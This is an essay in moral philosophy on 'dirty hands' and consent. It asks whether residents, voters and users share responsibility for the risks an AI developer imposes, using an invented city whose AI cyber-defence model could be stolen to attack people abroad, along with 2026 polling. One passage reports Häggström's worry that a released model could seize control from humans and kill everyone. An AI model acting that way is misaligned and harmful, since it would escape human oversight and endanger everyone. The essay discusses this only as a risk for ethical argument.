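# Whether people who rely on a protective system share responsibility for harms its developers impose

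## Dirty hands and the kinds of responsibility that can be shared

Most people depend on some protective system, an institution or technology that keeps them from harm, such as a police force, an army or an AI system that defends a city's computers. Protecting them sometimes wrongs or endangers others. Philosophers discuss whether the people protected share responsibility for that harm under the heading of dirty hands, and the question is familiar in the case of citizens and their governments. A person gets dirty hands by doing something that is right overall but still wrongs someone. The question now also applies to private companies, because AI developers (the organisations that build AI systems and decide how to train, secure and release them) can protect the public with systems that would do great damage if stolen.

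### Walzer's ticking bomb

The term "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer answered that no one can, basing his answer on a case that writers still use.

A politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds the city in the middle of a bombing campaign. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. The politician thinks torture is always wrong and said so, often and angrily, when he ran for office. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

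Walzer thinks the order is right. Judged by its consequences, it is exactly what the politician should do, and a leader who refused might also fail in the duties of his office. Yet Walzer holds that the politician has committed a moral crime and is actually guilty, not just troubled by guilt. He argues that people do not in practice treat serious moral rules as useful summaries of past calculations that become void whenever a new calculation goes the other way. When they break such a rule in a good cause, they offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse typically admits a fault while a justification denies one. So the rule against torture still applies when the politician breaks it, and the prisoner is wronged even if his answers save everyone in the buildings.

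Walzer has set different thresholds for how grave the danger must be. His 1973 essay treats a candidate's corrupt deal with a ward boss over school-building contracts as a case of dirty hands, alongside torture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, his later writing on war requires a threat to the survival of a whole community. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, report that he still accepts a lower threshold in peacetime. The peacetime threshold matters for protective systems because many of them save modest numbers of lives in ordinary years.

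### What marks a case of dirty hands

Theorists have not settled on a definition. Kirby (2023), in *The Institutional Laundry*, works with six marks that the political theorist Stephen de Wijze proposed:

1. The agent faces a genuine moral conflict and cannot avoid it.
2. One course of action requires a justified violation of persons or of cherished values.
3. Taking that course leaves a moral remainder on the agent.
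4. The agent acts mainly for strong moral reasons.
5. The agent aims at the lesser evil.
6. Such cases arise more often in politics, and often with more at stake.

The torture order has all six marks, but the sixth only describes where these cases tend to occur. *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (Nick, 2019) uses an example from the philosopher Tony Coady that involves no politician. In it, escaped concentration camp prisoners will stay hidden only if someone smothers a crying child.

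Nick also separates dirty hands from everyday moral conflicts. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for coffee so that she can help at a road accident may well regret it, but she does not have dirty hands. The difference is how deeply a person ought to be committed to the value she gives up, and Nick accepts that this leaves a considerable grey area.

The moral remainder is what stays with a person after a justified wrong, and writers disagree about what that is. Walzer thinks it is guilt, which calls for a penalty of definite size. Bernard Williams described "agent-regret", the feeling of someone whose action led to something terrible although she did nothing wrong. De Wijze thinks this is too weak for a torturer and plain remorse too strong, since remorse would suggest that the act had no justification. He proposes "tragic-remorse", in which the agent recognises both the violation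 and the circumstances that forced it, and feels bound to explain herself and repair what she can. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that the remainder may be a duty to make reparations. For Garrett Cullity, as Primoratz (2007) summarises him in *Politics and Morality*, the answer depends on how the agent got into the dilemma. Regret is enough if she faced it through no fault of her own, but if her earlier conduct brought it about, she has wronged the victims and should feel remorse.

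Some philosophers deny that any wrong remains when a leader justifiably does what would normally be a moral crime. Kai Nielsen accepts that leaders must sometimes do such things, but he thinks a leader who picks the lesser evil has done right. She may feel guilty without being guilty, and he calls the idea of dirty hands "a conceptual confusion". Nick replies with the notion of a pro tanto reason, one that has real weight even though other reasons can outweigh it. A particle pulled north by a strong force and south by a weaker one moves north, but more slowly than it would without the southward force. Likewise, the reason against torture keeps its weight even when the reason to save lives outweighs it. This removes the contradiction in calling an act both right and wrong, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, defenders of dirty hands mean that the whole act is wrong, not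 only that it is wrong in one respect. Outweighed reasons also don't always leave guilt behind, since a parent can regret punishing a child without having done anything immoral. Nick's reply is strongest where the outweighed reason was somebody's claim not to be treated that way, because that person still has a complaint.

### From politicians to citizens

Walzer's politician acts on behalf of other people and in their name. Walzer only hints that those people might share the wrong, remarking in his closing lines that citizens cannot punish such leaders without dirtying their own hands. Later writers drew the conclusion more firmly. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1987 that when an official does wrong for the citizens he does it with their consent, "not only in our name but on our principles". The thesis of democratic dirty hands holds that when officials of a democracy get dirty hands, the citizens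 share the wrong. Neil Levy, in a chapter of the volume that Primoratz edited, supports the thesis by arguing that justified wrongs are a predictable part of political life, so people who elect officials hand them the burden of committing those wrongs.

Kirby points out that if citizens share their officials' dirty hands, they seem to lose the standing to punish those officials, and perhaps also the standing to blame them.

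The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Thompson offers neither argument nor survey evidence for this claim, and that he treats a divided public as if it were of one mind. Suppose leaders torture an innocent child so that the child's parent will reveal where a bomb is. Some citizens will think the leaders should not have done it, even to find the bomb. It is hard to see how the leaders acted on these dissenters' principles, and any account of shared responsibility has to distinguish the dissenters from the citizens who approved.

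### Whether dirty hands can be democratic

The political theorists David Shugarman and Maureen Ramsay attack an earlier step in the thesis, arguing that dirty hands cannot be democratic at all. If they are right, a leader who lies or tortures for the public good has stepped outside democratic politics and committed an ordinary wrong. *In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands* (Nick, 2019) identifies three arguments in their work and rejects all of them.

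Shugarman mainly argues that lies and secrecy turn citizens into onlookers, so a leader who uses them destroys the self-government she claims to serve. Nick replies with the example of Abraham Lincoln as portrayed in the film *Lincoln*, who gets the constitutional amendment against slavery passed by deceiving factions of his own party and offering government jobs to Democrats who are leaving office. A democracy with that deceit in its past is still more democratic than one that keeps slaves.

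Ramsay doubts that leaders can in practice judge when a wrong is worth committing, because they are biased and good at deceiving themselves, and she thinks the damage to accountability and consent will always outweigh the gain. Nick imagines an election official in Germany in 1932 who could keep the Nazis from becoming the largest party by letting someone stuff the ballot boxes, which would have betrayed democracy but might also have saved it.

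Both critics add that resorting to dirty hands shows that democracy has already lapsed. Nick thinks they expect too much of agreement, because even an ideal democracy would contain people who disagree about justice itself, and it could face criminals or hostile states that leave it only bad options.

Nick's examples establish that dirty hands can serve democratic ends. They are weaker evidence that leaders can recognise when this is so, and much of the 1932 case's force comes from hindsight. Ramsay's doubts about political judgement are therefore still a reason to keep such decisions rare and make them public. But the thesis that citizens share the wrong does not fail at the outset, and whether it holds depends on what connects a given citizen to a given act.

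### Blame, repair and duties for the future

We need to specify the kind of responsibility before asking who shares it. Culpability is the kind that makes blame appropriate. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is culpable, and others may rightly condemn or punish her.

Liability to repair is a duty to compensate for a harm or put it right, and a person can have it without being to blame. Kirby gives the example of a parent who has to clean up a child's mess even though it isn't the parent's fault. An insurer that pays for a doctor's negligence is in the same position.

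A forward-looking duty concerns future harm. A tenant who notices a loose rail on a shared staircase ought to tell the landlord, even though she did not loosen it and owes nothing to anyone who fell last year. Leaders have duties like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who pleads necessity for a wrong must try to change the conditions that made it necessary, or the plea is unconvincing.

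Kirby insists that liability to repair a harm is not enough for dirty hands, which require a person to own the act. Nozick suggests instead that the remainder may simply be a duty of reparation. The distinction matters a great deal for people who only benefit from a wrong, because they might owe the victims something without having anything to feel guilty about. Similarly, someone who agrees with Nielsen that the leader did nothing wrong can still hold that the victim should not bear the loss alone.

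Blame and compensation are shared differently. As Nick notes, responsibility for an outcome is not a fixed quantity, so a larger share for one person does not mean a smaller share for another. A council is no less culpable because voters are culpable too. Compensation, however, is limited by the size of the loss, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe.

### Four grounds for sharing responsibility

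A protected person might share responsibility on any of four grounds. She may have consented to the wrong or the risk. She may count as accepting it because she expects to be safe, which is de Wijze's argument about citizens. She may have authorised someone to act in her name, so that the act is in some sense her own. Or she may have done something that contributed to the wrong.

It makes sense to judge these in order, starting with consent, the most direct link, because someone who has genuinely consented to a wrong can hardly disown it. Expectation of protection comes next because its defenders rely on it where consent was neither sought nor given. Authorisation requires a standing relationship between the person and whoever acts for her, but not her agreement to the particular act. Contribution requires neither, since a stranger can contribute to a wrong. Kirby complains that writers on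 democratic dirty hands often conflate authorisation and contribution, although either can exist without the other.

### A city and its AI defence

In an invented city of 1,000,000 people, the elected council uses a private developer's AI cyber-defence system, which prevents 5 expected deaths there each year. The developer cannot build the defence without a model that can also attack. It knowingly accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will steal the model and use it to kill 500 people abroad, which is 0.5 expected deaths a year.

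The system is expected to save ten lives for every one lost, and it lowers a single resident's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000. But the losses fall unevenly. If each year's chance of a theft is independent of the others, the probability of a theft within ten years is about 1 per cent. So in roughly 99 decades out of 100, the system saves about 50 lives in the city and nobody abroad dies. In the remaining decade, 500 people abroad die, as many as the system saves in a century.

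Walzer's politician harms one man, deliberately and for certain, whereas the developer imposes a risk, meaning that it raises other people's chance of being harmed, and in nearly every year it causes no harm. A driver who speeds past a school also endangers the children at the gate, even on days when she hits none of them.

The developer's decision is open to judgement on the day it accepts the risk, whether or not a thief ever comes. The opposing view, that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes an injury, resembles one that Walzer finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a person who does something terrible for a good end has committed a crime only if the good end fails to arrive. Walzer rejects Merleau-Ponty's view, partly because outcomes have many causes and may come about by accident. He also describes a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks and no soldier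 knows whether his own is loaded. The blanks may spare a soldier's feelings, but they can hardly remove whatever responsibility he took on by serving, and the same reasoning applies to the developer.

A theft would change the kind of responsibility involved. Before the theft, people can be culpable for running the risk and can have forward-looking duties to guard the model better and prepare for the worst. After it, there are 500 deaths to compensate.

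This may not be a case of dirty hands at all, since the thief does the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Rubenstein's work on aid agencies in refugee camps where armed factions exploit the agencies' food and medicine. Rubenstein calls the agencies' hands "spattered" rather than dirty, because they do not intentionally do harm for the sake of some good. The developer does not intend any deaths either, but it made the dangerous thing itself, to protect one group of people while putting another at risk. If imposing that risk wrongs the people abroad, but the defence is still right overall, the developer has dirty hands in something close to Walzer's sense.

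Four people stand in different relations to the arrangement:

- The supporter lives in the city and voted for the council.
- The protester lives there too, voted against the council and protested.
- The subscriber pays the developer for its chatbot.
- The outsider lives abroad, within reach of the stolen model, and neither uses the system, pays for it nor votes on it.

The outsider carries the risk and gets no protection in return. The subscriber pays the company that created the risk, but is paying for a chatbot. The supporter and the protester are equally protected, so if protection alone made people responsible, they would be equally responsible.

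## Whether people who use a system have consented to its risks

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Cutting a patient open, for example, would be assault without her agreement. Thompson uses consent differently when he writes that officials do wrong with the citizens' consent. The patient gives up a complaint of her own, whereas the citizen is supposed to become answerable for what an official does to somebody else.

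A passenger can accept a risk to himself and also share responsibility for a risk to others. If he accepts a lift from a friend he knows is drunk, he risks his own life and has less to complain about if he gets hurt. If he also tells the friend to drive faster through a village, he shares responsibility for endangering the people who live there, and they can complain about both men whatever the passenger agreed to. Residents of the city with the AI defence might likewise have accepted a risk to themselves, agreed to let the developer endanger people abroad, or done neither.

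### What valid consent needs

Valid consent has four requirements. The person has to know what she is agreeing to, including any risk that would matter to her decision. She needs a real chance to refuse, with consequences she can bear. She has to agree to something specific, because agreeing to one thing is not agreeing to whatever the other party does next. And she has to be entitled to consent, because the right at stake is hers or because its holder has let her decide.

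A patient's signature for a knee operation can fail any of these conditions. The surgeon might have hidden a serious risk of losing the leg, or the patient's employer might have threatened to sack her unless she had the operation. The surgeon might also operate on her hip, or the form might name her neighbour as the patient. When the conditions hold, her decision is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that the consent requirement gives one non-expert a veto over some treatments, however many people disagree with her.

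Nobody gave the city's residents a form like that. Anyone who thinks the residents consented has to point to something else they did, usually staying in the country, keeping silent, using the product, voting, or telling pollsters what they think.

### Staying put and keeping silent

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people who never promised to obey a government should still obey it because they consent tacitly, by their conduct. Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads benefits from its government, and so agrees to obey its laws for as long as they benefit.

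Locke limited what tacit consent implied. A landowner who had consented only tacitly could give up the land and leave, free of further obligation. Obeying the laws also did not make someone a full member of the society, because that required an express promise. So even on Locke's account, a traveller who has to keep to the speed limit has agreed to obey the law but has not endorsed everything the government does, such as torturing a prisoner.

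In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the argument because he thought most people had no real chance to refuse. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot seriously choose to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning, so staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws comes much closer to consenting.

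Many residents of a rich modern city could move more easily than Hume's peasant. But if the protester, who voted against the council, moved abroad, she would lose the protection of the AI defence and join the people whom a thief could kill with the stolen model.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can sometimes be consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have consented to the change. Simmons thinks silence counts in this way only under five conditions:

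1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows that it does.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

If any of the first three conditions fails, her silence may mean only that she was not paying attention. If either of the last two fails, she may have kept quiet because speaking up was too hard or too dangerous.

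The city's council could meet these conditions by publishing the developer's contract and the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of theft, setting a closing date for objections and providing a simple form for making them. A resident who read all that and let the date pass would have done something like consenting. Without such a procedure, her silence doesn't signal consent, because she is only going about her ordinary life. Even with one, the protester's objections could not count as silent consent.

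Simmons also distinguishes consent, which is an act that changes what other people may do, from approval, which is a state of mind. Someone who approves of her government, and would have agreed to it if asked, has still not consented to it.

People cannot consent to acts they don't know about, and officials hide many of the acts that interest writers on dirty hands. Nick gives the example of John Major, the British prime minister, whose secret contacts with the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, leaked in 1993. Voters could approve or condemn the contacts once they knew, but they could not have consented to them beforehand. De Wijze tries to avoid this difficulty with a separate argument, suggesting that citizens consent implicitly by expecting protection.

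### Hansson's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent cannot work for a risk that falls on many people at once, even if the developer asks everyone. A patient can veto her own operation because her refusal stops only that operation. If everyone near a planned airport had the same power, any one of them could stop it from being built.

Unanimous consent is very unlikely in a large city, even if almost everyone would agree. If each of the city's 1,000,000 residents had a 1-in-100,000 chance of refusing the AI defence, and they decided independently, the probability that all of them would agree is about 1 in 22,000. A few people might also refuse in the hope that someone would pay them to change their minds.

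Giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large project, but if a project goes ahead without one, some people bear a risk they never accepted. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) quotes Hansson's view that it would be inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

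Hansson's two further objections both apply to the city. First, nobody can say exactly who is at risk, since the thief would choose the victims. Second, asking for consent means giving people a finished proposal to accept or reject, when they might have preferred to help shape it. Residents who could suggest alternatives might ask for a more expensive defence with a better-guarded model.

Not every risk imposed without unanimous consent is wrong. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and few people think driving should stop until all of them agree. But the dilemma does show that a shared risk must be justified by something other than unanimous consent, such as a fair vote or a fair division of benefits and burdens. People who opposed a project that goes ahead on that basis have still not consented to its risks.

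### Häggström's taxi driver

Häggström applies this reasoning to advanced AI, beginning with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with his two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would say no.

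Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the AI model GPT-5. Häggström thinks that releasing such a model carries some risk that it will seize control from humans and perhaps kill everyone. He admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks Altman has a greater duty of restraint than the driver for three reasons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the gamble could kill eight billion people instead of four, and the driver at least asks for consent, while Altman, by Häggström's account, had asked very few people or none.

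GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and no such catastrophe followed, but a taxi driver who jumps a canal and lands safely has still risked the passengers' lives. The comparison is weak because it leaves out the benefit of taking the risk. The city's defence is expected to save ten lives for every one lost, and a small risk might be worth taking in the taxi too if a passenger were having a stroke and the hospital lay across the canal. However, everyone in the taxi would share both the gain and the danger. The outsider is more like a pedestrian on the far side of the bridge, who might be killed by the car and has nothing to gain from the jump.

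People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept to continue AI development, and puts his own at 2 per cent. A developer who adopted that figure would impose Aaronson's judgement on everyone who would accept less risk.

Häggström adds that such a limit is dangerous if each company applies it separately to each new model. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below one half at the 35th release. Consent to a risk must therefore also be for a definite period. A resident who accepts the city's 1-in-1,000 risk for one year has not accepted the risk of about 9.5 per cent that accumulates over a century.

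Häggström accepts Hansson's dilemma and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on this scale. He still thinks that AI companies act unjustly if they proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects the companies to cause havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society even if their plans succeed, and he argues that people have a claim to a say in that. He asks for elections with campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it, and he wrote in August 2025 that none of this was in place.

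This demand is reasonable, but "consent" is a loose word for it. A voter on the losing side cannot opt out, so by Hansson's standard she has not consented, even if the election was fair and its result is legitimate and binds her. An election also includes only the people who can vote in it, while the danger Häggström describes reaches everyone.

People could also decide collectively by handing the decision to a trustee. Downes, in *When One Affects Many*, summarises a proposal by Anouk Ruhaak, who observes that one person's consent often affects many others. She would have a fiduciary manage people's rights for them, with a legal duty to put their interests before its own. Such a trustee might bargain with a developer far better than a million separate residents could, but it would protect their interests without giving each of them a choice.

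### Whether using AI is consenting to it

Critics often complain that AI companies never sought permission. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, for example, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Some defenders reply that people have shown they want chatbots by using them.

There is a good case for this reply, since adults keep choosing a service whose risks newspapers report widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that even leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown. Yet Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and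 AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four use chatbots daily. A climber who has read about deaths on a mountain and goes back every summer accepts the danger without signing anything. Cancelling a subscription is also much easier than emigrating, so Hume's objection to Locke has less force here.

The first objection is that many people do not know enough to consent. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI. Fourteen per cent answered "a great deal", 31 per cent "a good amount", 34 per cent "just some" and 19 per cent "hardly anything". These answers are self-assessments, and consenting to a risk does not require expertise, but it does depend on more specific information than the survey covered. A subscriber could know a great deal about chatbots without having heard that the developer keeps a model that can attack computers, or how likely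 someone is to steal it.

A second objection is that people may have no reasonable alternative to using a system. An office worker whose employer has adopted an AI system may have to use it or look for another job. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans in August 2024 how much control they had over the use of AI in their lives, 41 per cent said "not too much" and 18 per cent said "none". But a feeling of no control is weak evidence that nobody can refuse AI, and many people do manage without it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 survey, found that 38 per cent of adults never used AI for personal activities and 45 per cent never used it for work.

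A more serious difficulty is that those non-users face the same risk as users. A climber can avoid an avalanche by staying home, but someone who cancels her chatbot subscription remains just as exposed to a stolen model. Since she cannot decline the risk by refusing the product, using it cannot count as accepting the risk.

Accepting terms of service does not show that users have consented to the risks a developer imposes. Few people read the terms before clicking "agree", and courts can hold people to contracts they have not read, so a contract can be binding without informed consent. More importantly, the terms cover the user's dealings with the company, such as fees, data and whom she can sue if the product fails. Hansson allows that informed consent may suit a company's relations with individual customers. If a developer plainly warned subscribers that its chatbot sometimes gives bad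 medical advice, a subscriber who kept using it could validly accept that risk to herself. She would not have agreed to the company's other projects, just as someone who buys aspirin does not agree to everything the drug company does in its laboratories.

Users' opinions fit this narrow reading. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that even heavy users of AI gave more negative answers about it than positive ones, by 34 per cent to 23 per cent. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed in an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, regularly uses AI to create assignments but complains that the president lets AI companies do whatever they want. It would be strange to say that she consented to this policy by using a chatbot to write a test.

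### The outsider's claim

Suppose none of these problems existed, and the subscriber read a full audit of the developer's security, understood the 1-in-1,000 risk, had several good alternatives and signed a document accepting the danger. If a thief then used the model against her, she would have little complaint against the developer. The outsider, who signed nothing, would have the same complaint as before, because the subscriber can't waive another person's right not to be endangered.

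Even if all 1,000,000 residents signed, they would waive only their own claims, not the outsider's. The council can't act for her as a parent acts for a child, because it has no authority over people abroad. Her own government might have that authority. If it signed a treaty accepting the risk in return for a share in the protection or a guarantee of compensation, she would be in roughly the same position as a citizen whose leaders accepted a risk for her, but the city case includes no such treaty.

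Hansson has suggested elsewhere that people may expose one another to risks if the arrangement is fair and benefits everyone, as with drivers who endanger each other but all get to use the roads. This could justify some risks without anyone's consent, but not the risk to the outsider, who bears part of the city's danger and gets nothing in return.

Signing would still change the subscriber's own position if the document told her that the developer was endangering people abroad and she agreed to that too. She could no longer plead ignorance, and she would be like a passenger who tells a drunk driver to go faster. Her consent does nothing for the people at risk, but the better informed it is, the harder it becomes for her to disown the risk.

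### The 2026 midterm elections

Häggström wanted elections centred on AI risk, and the US midterms of November 2026 came closer to that than anything he could have pointed to a year earlier. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in several races turned unease about data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, against Republican opponents. Greg Casar, chair of the progressive caucus in the House of Representatives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

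The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes in the midterms, outside certain local races and ballot measures. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, supports that judgement. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About 6 in 10 said that AI will do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026).

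Voters did decide some AI questions directly. Hashim counts over 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Consent requires knowing what one is consenting to, and these voters knew what sort of building they were voting on and where it would stand. But most of the votes were refusals, and they concerned land and buildings, not what probability of a stolen model is acceptable.

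Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, though it would still need the president's signature. Officials would then decide which risks to allow. Whether a vote for those officials authorises the risks they allow depends on when one person can act in another's name. AI has become a campaign issue, so Häggström's complaint that "we have none of this" is out of date, but his larger demand for an informed electorate that chooses how much risk to run remains unmet.

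### What polls can show

Polls measure opinion about AI more directly than elections do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64 per cent said the pace of AI development in the United States was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Those who said "too fast" included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

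The answers a survey offers affect such results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63 per cent for "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's figure. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were "not sure", and only 19 per cent chose "at about the right pace". AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, so almost no one was counted as undecided. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the surveys, but some of the people who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right may simply have had no view.

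The best polling evidence that people accept AI is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted it to slow down, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many Americans, then, think the risk may be worth taking if AI is better controlled.

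Even this is approval in Simmons's sense, not consent. Someone who tells a pollster that heart surgery is a good thing has not agreed to an operation. The respondents gave nobody permission to do anything, and refusing would not have stopped anything. And 2,051 people could not consent for the rest of the country, let alone for people abroad, whom neither survey included.

Polls are better at disproving consent than at establishing it. If a developer claims that the public has silently agreed to the current pace, the 64 per cent who call it too fast are strong evidence against the claim. Polls also help in judging whether elections offer a real choice. Labow reports that 39 per cent of respondents in the AP-NORC survey said neither main party could be trusted to handle AI well, and a voter who thinks that may be unable to refuse by voting.

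### The four people in the city

The supporter voted for the council, but how far she consented to the risk depends on what she knew. If the council campaigned on the AI defence and published the risk to people abroad, she has come close to agreeing to that risk and would find it hard to disown. If the contract was secret, or was one line in a long programme, she agreed to little more than being governed by the council.

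The protester has not consented to the system's risks. She receives the same protection as the supporter, but she openly refused in the ways available to her, so it makes no sense to infer tacit consent from her conduct.

The subscriber has consented, at most, to the risks of using a chatbot. Her payments may connect her to the developer in some other way, but by paying she has not agreed to the attack model, which she may never have heard of.

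The outsider has not consented to the risk, and nobody in the city had the authority to consent for her. She still has a claim against being put at risk, even if everyone else in the case consented.

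## Whether expecting protection means accepting the wrongs that provide it

The protester voted against the council and objected in public, so she has not consented to the AI defence. But she still expects the council to keep her safe. If a cyberattack cut off the power while she was on an operating table, her family would want to know why nobody had prevented it. De Wijze argues that expectations like hers make citizens share responsibility for the wrongs their leaders commit to protect them. His argument does not depend on a vote, signature or public debate, so if it is sound, it applies even to wrongs that officials commit in secret.

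### De Wijze's argument

De Wijze published the argument in 2018 in *The Monist*, a philosophy journal. Going by Nick's summary, it runs as follows:

1. Politicians who get dirty hands commit a justified wrong in the best interests of their citizens.
2. They act for the public good and not for personal gain, and all citizens stand to benefit.
3. Citizens rightly expect politicians to protect them from harm, even when every available option has a moral cost.
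4. Citizens therefore implicitly consent to their politicians getting dirty hands for them.
5. This consent makes citizens accessories, meaning people who share responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits.
6. Since everyone benefits, the public's responsibility falls equally on all its members, however they voted and however active they are in politics.

Politicians are still more responsible than citizens, because they hold special powers and make the decision. But a citizen cannot reduce her own share of responsibility by insisting that the politician did not act in her name.

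The argument grew out of De Wijze's *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014). There he called protecting citizens from threats the first and most important duty of any government, and noted that leaders may have to act in secret or before they can consult anyone. He also asked whether citizens who explicitly reject dirty hands are as dirty as everyone else, a question he left open in 2014 but had answered yes to by 2018.

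A table in the 2014 paper also lists the public as complicit in dirty hands but not in a politician's straightforwardly immoral acts. This makes sense if complicity comes from expecting protection, because a politician who takes bribes protects nobody by doing so. But this view seems to make a citizen's responsibility depend on whether her leaders judged well. Suppose Walzer's politician orders the torture on flimsy evidence, so that the order is unjustified. No citizen would then share the blame, not even those who cheered. If the evidence had been good, even a citizen who spent the day protesting outside the prison would have shared the blame.

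Levy makes a similar claim in stronger words. Kirby quotes him as saying that everyone knows politicians' actions are often grubby and sometimes downright dirty, and that "We ask them to get their hands dirty on our behalf". Summarising Levy's chapter, Primoratz adds that asking someone else to bear this burden might itself be a dirty act. In *Dirty hands and clean gloves*, Bellamy (2010) also holds that citizens share the dirt of the politicians who serve them, because citizens make dirty politics legitimate.

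Asking for something is more than expecting it, because a request is an act that happens at a particular time. It is hard to say when most citizens made this request, since few candidates promise to torture prisoners and few voters ask them to. Levy has to infer the request from what citizens already know and want, so his claim, like de Wijze's, depends on what it means to expect something.

### Predicting, demanding and accepting

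A commuter may "expect" the 8.15 train to be late, meaning that she predicts it will be, because it usually is. She may also "expect" it to run on time, meaning that she demands it, because she has paid for a ticket. Neither means that she accepts the delay, which would involve agreeing to put up with it or at least giving up her complaint.

People take the same double attitude to politicians. *How should we judge politicians*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British philosophy organisation, observes that people want politicians to be good and to act morally for them. Yet in a 2018 poll of 1,001 British adults, only 19 per cent trusted politicians. Many people evidently demand honesty from politicians but predict that they will lie. If predicting a wrong meant accepting it, a politician known for lying would have permission to lie.

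The political theorist Glen Newey comes close to saying that people who expect protection accept the wrongs that provide it. De Wijze cites his view that politicians sometimes have a duty to deceive the public, because citizens can hold "a legitimate expectation that they be lied to". Expecting deception does go with accepting it in some practices. A poker player expects her opponents to bluff and, by sitting down to play, accepts that they may. But she chose to play, she knows the rules, and the bluffs deceive only people who made the same choice. She has not agreed that the other players may steal from spectators. Most citizens never chose to join their state, and the wrongs it commits to protect them may harm people who don't belong to it.

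Levy's appeal to common knowledge also relies on prediction, and the political conduct people commonly know about is fairly mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his examples of ordinary dirty politics, such as making deals, distributing favours and compromising with interests one abhors, and argues that much of this is not immoral. A leader who passes over a better-qualified colleague to give a ministry to a competent member of a coalition partner has done something disappointing but not wrong. A voter can know that politicians trade favours without knowing that they order torture, or that the council's supplier keeps a model that could kill 500 people abroad.

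De Wijze's word "rightly" suggests a demand, not a prediction. Citizens have a claim to protection, and a leader who let them die to keep his conscience clean would fail them. That is plausible, but people can have a claim to protection without accepting every way of providing it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who hires a debt collector authorises him to recover the money, but not to torture the debtor, even if nothing else would work.

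A defender might reply that the stakes in politics are much higher. According to the encyclopedia, though, few political decisions are momentous enough to make politics a special case. A simpler answer is that high stakes can help justify an act but cannot change what anybody accepted. If the client needed the money for his child's urgent operation, the torture would be easier to excuse, but he would still not have agreed to it.

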